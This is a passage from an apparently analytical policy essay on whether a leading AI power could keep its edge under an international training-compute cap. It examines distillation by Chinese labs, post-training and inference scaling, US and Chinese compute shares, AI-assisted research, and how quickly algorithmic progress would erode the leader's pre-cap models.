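The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment. The Ministry of Commerce also called the charges groundless, but most of its reply defended distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many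 Chinese models. The ministry saw a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in an ordinary commercial matter, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

Computer Weekly adds that American developers face many accusations of training their own models on other people's data without permission. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the leader's advantage leaks, which depends on whether the extraction took place and how much it helped.

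### How much distillation helped

The accusers think distillation helped the Chinese companies a great deal. The joint advisory calls it the "critical core" of their development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to Chinese talent, distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic's September report says that in the company's own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

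Independent analysts are more doubtful, at least about some of the companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expects DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next large model, and says a small team was probably responsible, without the wider organisation knowing. It considers Moonshot's and MiniMax's use much broader. The Zyphra post says developers mostly use distilled text to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and the large gains come from the reinforcement learning.

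The figures fit Interconnects' distinction. If an exchange averages 2,000 fragments, DeepSeek obtained about 300 million and MiniMax about 26 billion.

Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with the view that distillation accounts for most of the progress. At its release, it topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that the model challenged the view that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. One leaderboard can't settle this, particularly as a model trained on another's outputs can sometimes surpass it, but a first place is difficult to explain by copying alone.

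EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the official and company disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, which only its developer could do. On the present evidence, distillation saved some Chinese developers time and money, but nobody outside those companies knows how far behind they would be without it.

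A compute cap would do little to stop this kind of distillation. All 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation would come to about 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 50 billion weights on them once takes roughly 10^22 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the strictest cap and about the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. A follower that already had a reasonable model could therefore train it on a large amount of the leader's text without coming near the cap.

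### Secrecy in the two cases

Nuclear states keep their test data classified, and foreign observers cannot learn a warhead's design while it sits in a silo. A distant seismologist can estimate the yield of an underground explosion but cannot learn how the device was built. A rival needs a spy to find out more, and in 1999 a US congressional committee accused China of stealing design information this way.

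Developers sell access to their models' answers, and a rival can train its own model on millions of those answers. But customers never receive the weights or the records of training runs, and developers often hide the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. Anthropic says that most attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning have failed, but that some have succeeded. Stealing the weights would be more like stealing a complete warhead design, because it would give the rival the whole model at once.

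The law protects a model's answers less well than it protects nuclear secrets. Export controls on chips do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation (Fortune, 2026). In April the US government pledged to fight the practice, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that its plan will worry Chinese laboratories.

A leak can also spread further than a stolen warhead design normally would. If a follower distils the leader's model and publishes the weights of the resulting model, every other country gains part of the leader's advantage. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private, but Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3.

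Each leak would probably matter more under a cap. In open competition the leader replaces its best model every few months, so a follower that relies on distillation is always copying a model that will soon be out of date. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made this argument on the day of the September advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." A strict cap would slow the leader's progress, perhaps for decades, while the follower kept collecting answers from much the same model.

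### If the leader stopped selling access

The leader could respond by withdrawing its best models from the market once the cap was in force. The rules would still allow it to run them for its own government, its laboratories and a few trusted companies.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that restricting access to a model makes distillation much harder. In April 2026 it released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. Anthropic reported in September that seven Chinese laboratories had targeted its public models, but that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. However, it can report only the attempts it notices.

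If the leader withdrew a model, a rival would still have the transcripts it had collected and the student models it had trained on them, and it could keep using any American model with published weights. The leader would therefore best protect its advantage by withholding a model from outside users from the start.

By withholding its best model, the leader would also give up income and a regular supply of conversations from which its developers learn where the model fails. Withholding it would also weaken MIRI's argument that the public should keep the benefits of existing AI services. As a compromise, the leader could sell a weaker model and reserve the strongest. Customers would keep most of those services, and a follower could distil only from the weaker model, which would usually be a worse teacher.

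## Post-training and AI-assisted research under a cap

The third premise is that the leader could keep improving its pre-cap models under the cap. Even if it withheld its best model from customers, its own developers could train that model further, let it work longer on each problem, or use it to search for better methods. The cap might rule out further training, depending on what it counts, but running the model uses none of the permitted training compute.

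### Learning from successful attempts

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve on problems for which nobody has supplied a good answer, as long as a program can check its attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a common version of the method on maths problems. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to one problem. Suppose 4 of them are correct.
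2. A checking program gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. The training program subtracts the average from each score. Each correct answer now has a value of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A weak model therefore wastes most of its attempts at hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is 15 percent when p is 1 in 100, and 0.16 percent when p is 1 in 10,000.

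AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. If language models could learn this way, a pretraining cap would restrict nobody. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers this impractical for now, because the number of possible texts is enormous and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. This is why developers still pretrain their models.

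### Longer reasoning with the same weights

A model can also do better without any change to its weights. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) mentions several ways to improve reasoning with more inference compute. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, search through a tree of partial solutions, or answer several times and take the most common result.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If it answers five times and uses the majority answer, it will be right 68 percent of the time. With 25 answers, it will be right 85 percent of the time. If a program can check the answers, as it can for many coding tasks, the model needs only one correct attempt, and there is a 99 percent chance that five attempts will include one.

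These figures probably overstate the gain from voting, because they assume that the attempts are independent, and models tend to repeat their mistakes. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions the model gets wrong more often than right. Generating 25 answers takes 25 times as much computation as generating one, so the side with more chips can use voting more often.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model more when the model is allowed to reason for longer. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem during training, instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better.

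### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute, and C is the compute spent so far. M is the compute at which it has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

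In an example with invented numbers, a model initially solves 30 percent of the problems and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with M at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. It solves 45 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 54 percent after 2,000, 58 percent after 4,000 and just under 60 percent after 8,000. Each doubling requires twice as much additional compute as the one before and improves the score by less.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the second half. But a ceiling applies only to one combination of model, method and set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement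 learning compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models were once trained with about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training compute raises total training compute by only 2 percent, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it.

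Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough because the data are limited and the savings vary by benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. One explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, because doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had time for while competitors were gaining on it.

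The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the size of each run would not restrict most experiments.

Developers could not keep improving models through post-training with little extra compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If pre-training used 100 times as much compute as post-training at the start, it would use 10 times as much after four months and the same amount after eight. Each further tenfold increase in post-training would multiply total training compute by more than five. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6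 to use more than GPT-4.5.

Developers seldom publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training. But Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

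### What a pretraining cap would leave open

A pretraining cap would allow all of this further training. If Epoch AI's tenfold saving held at every scale, a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and heavy post-training could match an older kind of model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trailing power could use post-training to approach the original level of the leader's pre-cap model, but the leader could apply the same post-training to that model.

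A cap that covers post-training would restrict both sides much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1-Zero's base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If so, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than MIRI's draft would allow for further training of an old model.

A cap on training compute would have to specify which computation counts. For each token (a fragment of text) in an answer, a model performs about two operations per weight to generate it and about six to train on it. If a developer trains on every answer, generating them accounts for a quarter of the total. If the model generates ten answers for each one used in training, generation accounts for 77 percent, and inspectors who counted only the training step would miss most of the computation. Developers may also use a second model to grade the answers, which adds further computation.

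The leader's extra chips could help less as both sides do more reinforcement learning. Suppose both start from the same model and follow the S-shaped curve in the earlier example, but the leader can use seven times as much compute for reinforcement learning. When the trailing power has used 1,000 GPU-hours and the leader 7,000, their models solve 45 and 59 percent of the problems, respectively. When both have used four times as much, their models solve 58 and 60 percent. The lead shrinks from 14 percentage points to 2, even though the leader still has seven times the compute.

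To stay ahead, the leader would have to raise the level of capability that can be reached under the cap, and a stronger pre-cap model might let it do so. Shen and colleagues tested how a base model's strength affects later reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles. They chose chess because a program can check every move and the experiments take little enough compute to repeat at many model sizes.

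Models with a lower pretraining loss reliably solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on how much reinforcement learning the models had received. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also brought a larger gain for models that had seen more games. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on mathematical text and then trained on maths problems.

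If this holds for the largest models, a pretraining cap would favour the leader, because its pre-cap model would start ahead and gain more from each unit of further training. But the evidence comes from runs of at most about 10^20 FLOP in the chess experiments, and stronger models did not improve faster on easy puzzles, where they had little left to gain.

The best division of compute also changed with the budget. Small budgets were best used almost entirely for pretraining, but for the model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total grew. So developers with growing budgets already have reason to shift compute toward reinforcement learning, and a pretraining cap would push them further than they would otherwise choose to go.

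### American and Chinese compute

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77 and 12 percent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected how many chips each country would have at the end of 2025.

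| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| RAND | Total computing power in 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6 |
| CSIS | AI chips at the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |

The CSIS ratio is lower because it counts chips without adjusting for speed, and American data centres have faster chips. It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

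These figures put China's total at about 2 million H100 equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone may have had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had at least 1 million.

Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said that meeting daily demand took up "the vast majority of our compute", while OpenAI and others were putting massive resources into next-generation research (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that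 "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025).

Chinese companies want more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But Lin's account fits what outsiders know about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or the training runs themselves.

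The gap in compute left for research after serving customers can be wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose Chinese customers need 1.6 million of China's 2 million H100 equivalents, and American customers need three times as much, 4.8 million of the United States' 14 million. China would have 0.4 million left for research and the United States would have 9.2 million, or 23 times as many, even though the United States has only seven times as much compute in total.

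CSIS argues that a country's total number of chips is the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. CSIS thinks China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000. RAND agrees that a country with less compute can still train a competitive model, but points out that such a country can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. A cap would make RAND's point more important. If nobody may carry out the largest runs, China would gain nothing by concentrating chips for one, and chips would matter mainly for other work, such as experiments and serving users.

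How much the leader's extra chips would matter for experiments depends on the cap. At half speed, 400,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in under a minute, or about 1,700 such runs a day, and 17 runs a day at 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap in that range, even the trailing power could train more models than its researchers could plan and study. The leader's extra chips would be more useful for inference, or for reinforcement learning if the cap did not cover it. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a single experiment could occupy those 400,000 chips for almost two months, so the side with more chips could learn much faster.

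China's own chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China could also buy foreign chips. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in late 2025, but Beijing has reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips.

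### Old models as research assistants

The closest match to stockpile stewardship would be the leader using strong pre-cap models to find better methods within the cap. Nuclear laboratories judge a change to a warhead using computer codes calibrated on old explosions. Similarly, an AI developer could ask a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to suggest a change in the training method, write the program, try it on small models and analyse the results. The old model's own part in this work would use only inference.

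Developers already use AI to do some of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to rate the work. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

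1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at 0.26 and s at 10, research goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 26 percent instantly, the speedup would be only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work. This assumes that Anthropic's percentage is a share of working time, which may not be how its rating works. The general rule is called Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck.

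Outside tests show rapid progress on parts of research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its analysis. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

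Reproducing a paper is easier than deciding which question is worth an experiment, because the paper already gives the question, the method and the expected result. Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so it offers internal evidence. But outsiders can't check that evidence, and Anthropic sells the model it is rating.

Under a strict cap, such assistants might be more valuable than they are now. If small training runs are nearly free but there are too few people to design them and interpret the results, more capable assistants would relieve the shortage. The leader would have better assistants and more chips to run them on. RAND compares AI systems to employees and expects that a country with ten times the compute could field about ten times as many. MIRI's draft would restrict this research, whoever had the chips or the assistants.

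### When small experiments mislead

Methods that work best in small runs can do worse in large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that training on fewer problems at a time gave better results early in training but worse final performance, so someone who stopped the comparison early would have chosen the wrong method.

Chance can mislead researchers too. Khatri and colleagues repeated the same run three times and found a margin of error of about 2 percentage points in the estimated ceiling. A developer looking for improvements of 1 point would have to repeat each experiment many times. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 runs has an error of about half a point. A side with spare chips can do these extra runs more easily.

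A cap would reduce the problem of predicting how a method will work on a larger model, because developers could test each method on a new model of the largest size allowed. The leader would still face this problem with its pre-cap model. A method that improves a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may not suit one trained with 5 × 10^26, and the leader couldn't train a second model of that size to test it on.

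Its developers could still try the method briefly on the old model and extrapolate, much as Khatri and colleagues did with the first half of their longest run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best model size and several important settings changed predictably with training compute. Such predictions can reduce the number of large experiments, but they are reliable only for methods that stay stable as compute grows.

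### New abilities and direct tests

Stewardship has mainly kept tested warhead designs working. Researchers disagree, as Shen and colleagues describe, about whether reinforcement learning similarly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do or creates new abilities. One team found that base models solved at least as many problems as their post-trained versions when both had enough attempts at each. Another found that reinforcement learning combined existing skills into new ones.

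Their chess experiments support parts of both views. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability to one of the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but the larger ones improved little at solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

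For many practical purposes, it matters little whether reinforcement learning builds new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. A model that used to solve a problem once in a hundred attempts and now solves it nine times in ten is newly useful, particularly when its answers are hard to check. The distinction matters more for how long the leader could keep improving an old model under a pretraining cap. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the gains should eventually run out, but if it can build new skills from old ones, they might continue for much longer.

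The leader could also test the results in a way that nuclear laboratories cannot. Under the test ban, a laboratory can't explode an altered warhead to see whether it works, and it can trust its predictions only for designs within the range it has already tested. An AI developer can give a post-trained model new problems the same day and count how many it solves. Such tests can miss weaknesses, but they work just as well for a model unlike any the developer has built. The trailing power could test its own models the same way, so it would not need the leader's old records to find out whether an improvement had worked.

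## How long the lead would last, with and without a cap

The fourth premise is that the trailing power could not soon obtain equivalents of the leader's pre-cap models. The leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself, but it has less control over whether the trailing power trains an equivalent from scratch. The cap prevents this at first. It may become possible within the cap later, because developers keep finding methods that need less compute.

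### How an old model loses its value

A model's weights do not deteriorate, so a model trained in 2026 would answer questions just as well in 2036. It loses value because other developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the leader's old model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 5 × 10^25. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, an equivalent model would take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two, and would fit under the cap soon after that.

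If the old model used D times as much compute as the cap allows, and methods cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, the number of years until a new model matches the old one is

t = log D / log g

With g at 3, a 10-fold deficit closes in 2.1 years and a 100-fold deficit in 4.2. The larger deficit takes only twice as long to close because each year's improvement multiplies the gains from earlier years.

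Under a cap of 10^24, the deficit would be 500-fold and would take 5.7 years to close. For the first year and a half, the trailing power's new models would be worse than its old one, which used five times the permitted compute.

Cheaper chips don't shorten these times, because they help a country reach the cap sooner but don't raise it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

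Nuclear test data stay useful for decades because the physics they measure does not change. Measurements from a 1962 explosion still describe how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure, and faster computers let physicists learn more from them. The closest AI equivalent is a developer's records of past training runs, but these are less durable because they describe particular methods. For example, a scaling law fitted to one kind of neural network can give wrong predictions for its successor.

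### Newer estimates of the pace

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

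MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is close to what matters here. For each of several scores on an index of AI benchmarks, the analysis finds the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute. The median across scores is 16-fold and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

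The table gives the closing time in years at several of these rates.

| Compute saving per year | 10-fold deficit | 100-fold deficit | 500-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At Epoch AI's best guess, even the strictest cap would protect the leader's old model for less than three years.

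The high estimates are shaky, though. In MIRI's data, the yearly saving in training compute ranges from 2-fold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on the full post suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted this but objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models often use more inference compute, so some of the compute saved in training may have moved to inference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar direct comparison of individual models and found savings from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but it describes the method as quite unreliable.

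Part of the measured saving also comes from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A follower can't count on these savings if the leader withdraws its best model from the market. For a trailing power without access to a strong teacher, the lower figures in the range, from 2-fold to 6-fold, are probably safer to use.

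### When the old model keeps improving

The closing times in the table hold only if the trailing power learns new methods as soon as the leader does. If every method reached it a year late, each time would rise by one year. A single method that stayed secret permanently would matter less. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a secret method that halves it would give the leader about eight extra months.

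AI developers have become more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods that developers keep secret spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and researchers who change employers. MIRI's draft would make secrets harder to keep, because inspectors would see the code for any monitored run.

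The calculation also assumes that the leader does not improve its old model. If post-training improved the old model each year by as much as doubling its original compute would have, while better methods still tripled what a new run could achieve, the deficit would shrink only 1.5-fold a year. A 10-fold deficit would then take 5.7 years to close and a 100-fold deficit 11.4. If post-training improved the old model as fast as new methods improved new ones, the deficit would never close. Both the third and fourth premises therefore depend heavily on the rules on further training.

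### Whether a cap would slow progress in methods

The table also assumes that methods would keep improving at the old rate under the cap, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements introduced since 2012. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute.

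The main exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolating this trend, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that all the methods they studied together reduced the compute needed about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP. They attribute 88 percent of the larger reduction, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training text.

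On this account, some of the apparently steady progress in methods came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scales. A cap would stop developers from continuing to scale up. They would keep the savings available at the permitted size, but further savings would depend on new inventions and might come in occasional jumps instead of a threefold gain every year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues warn that regulatory limits on compute could slow progress in methods substantially. A cap could therefore make models become outdated more slowly, even if it did not restrict research.

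A cap may also make inventions harder to find. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented the advances that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied, because they use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the scale of 2023, far below even the strictest cap. Their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and don't cover better data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of recent progress, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that continued under a cap, old models would still become outdated quickly.

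### The effect of a ban on research

An agreement that also restricts research would slow the progress that closes the deficit. This could delay closing much more than lowering the cap would. At a threefold yearly saving, lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years to the closing time. If research restrictions cut the yearly saving from 3-fold to 1.2-fold, a 500-fold deficit would take 34 years to close instead of 5.7, and if they stopped progress completely, it would never close.

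A stricter agreement can preserve an old model's advantage for longer. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP without research restrictions, the leader's models from before the cap might stay ahead for two to nine years. With effective research restrictions, they could stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted.

Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to become more capable, potentially much more, even before an agreement takes effect. The same progress that would let a trailing power catch up would also defeat the cap, whose purpose is safety, so negotiators could not easily allow the catching up without also weakening the cap. They could instead reduce the leader's advantage by requiring it to retire its old models, as Miotti's draft does.

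### How quickly rivals have caught up

Observed delays between leaders and followers are much shorter than the time it would take to close a 100-fold deficit, which again suggests that published training runs overstate the leader's advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models with published weights matched the best private ones, often in less than a year. These studies don't compare the two countries directly, but Chinese developers have made open-weight models a large part of their strategy.

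Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* predicted in 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos within months. That forecast concerns a single, unusually strong model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a longer estimate, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Because this estimate is derived from compute, it is not an independent measure of how far apart the models are.

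A cap on training compute would make a six-month lead last longer, because a follower would have to close the same gap through better methods alone. Suppose that, without a cap, developers increase training compute fivefold a year and improve their methods enough to make each unit of compute three times as effective. Together these are worth a 15-fold increase in compute each year, so a six-month lead is worth a factor of about 3.9. If the cap equals the follower's largest past run, the follower needs 15 months to make up that factor. If the cap is a fifth of that run, it needs about 2.7 years.

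Under a cap, rivals would be trying to match the leader's old model, which would stay the same unless its developers improved it. Without a cap, the leader would be training its next model in the meantime.

### Why the gap might close without a cap

Some researchers expect followers to catch up even in open competition, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the second's 14-fold. With the scaling law they use, the difference in loss after t years is

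ΔL = A[(3.9^t × C)^−0.155 − (14^t × C)^−0.155]

where C is the compute that both used at the start and A is a constant. The difference is zero at first and peaks after about 3.3 years, at 24 percent of the reducible loss both developers began with. It falls to 10 percent after ten years and 1.4 percent after twenty, even though one developer is by then spending billions of times as much as the other. (Nobody could really increase spending for that long, but the formula shows how strongly diminishing returns work against the leader.)

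Their evidence from real models is mixed. The difference in scores on a broad exam between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has shrunk a great deal. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and for training on model-written text, since both can teach a model things that ordinary human text does not. A very small difference in loss might still decide who wins in direct competition.

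Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, now think that whether the two sides converge depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, their scores eventually converge because both approach that limit. If it has no limit, their scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

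For example, if one model fails at 1 percent of the steps in a task and another at 0.1 percent, the first completes 90 percent of ten-step tasks and the second 99 percent. If both later fail a tenth as often, they complete 99 and 99.9 percent, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. But the longest task each can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 for the first model and from 693 to 6,931 for the second, so the gap on that measure grows tenfold.

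The choice of measure matters less under a cap than in open competition. If the leader's old model stays the same while new models keep improving, a new one will eventually match it on any measure that rises with effective compute. In open competition, both sides keep improving, and a trailing government that cares about long, difficult tasks might fall further behind on them every year even as exam scores converge.

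### Why the gap might persist without a cap

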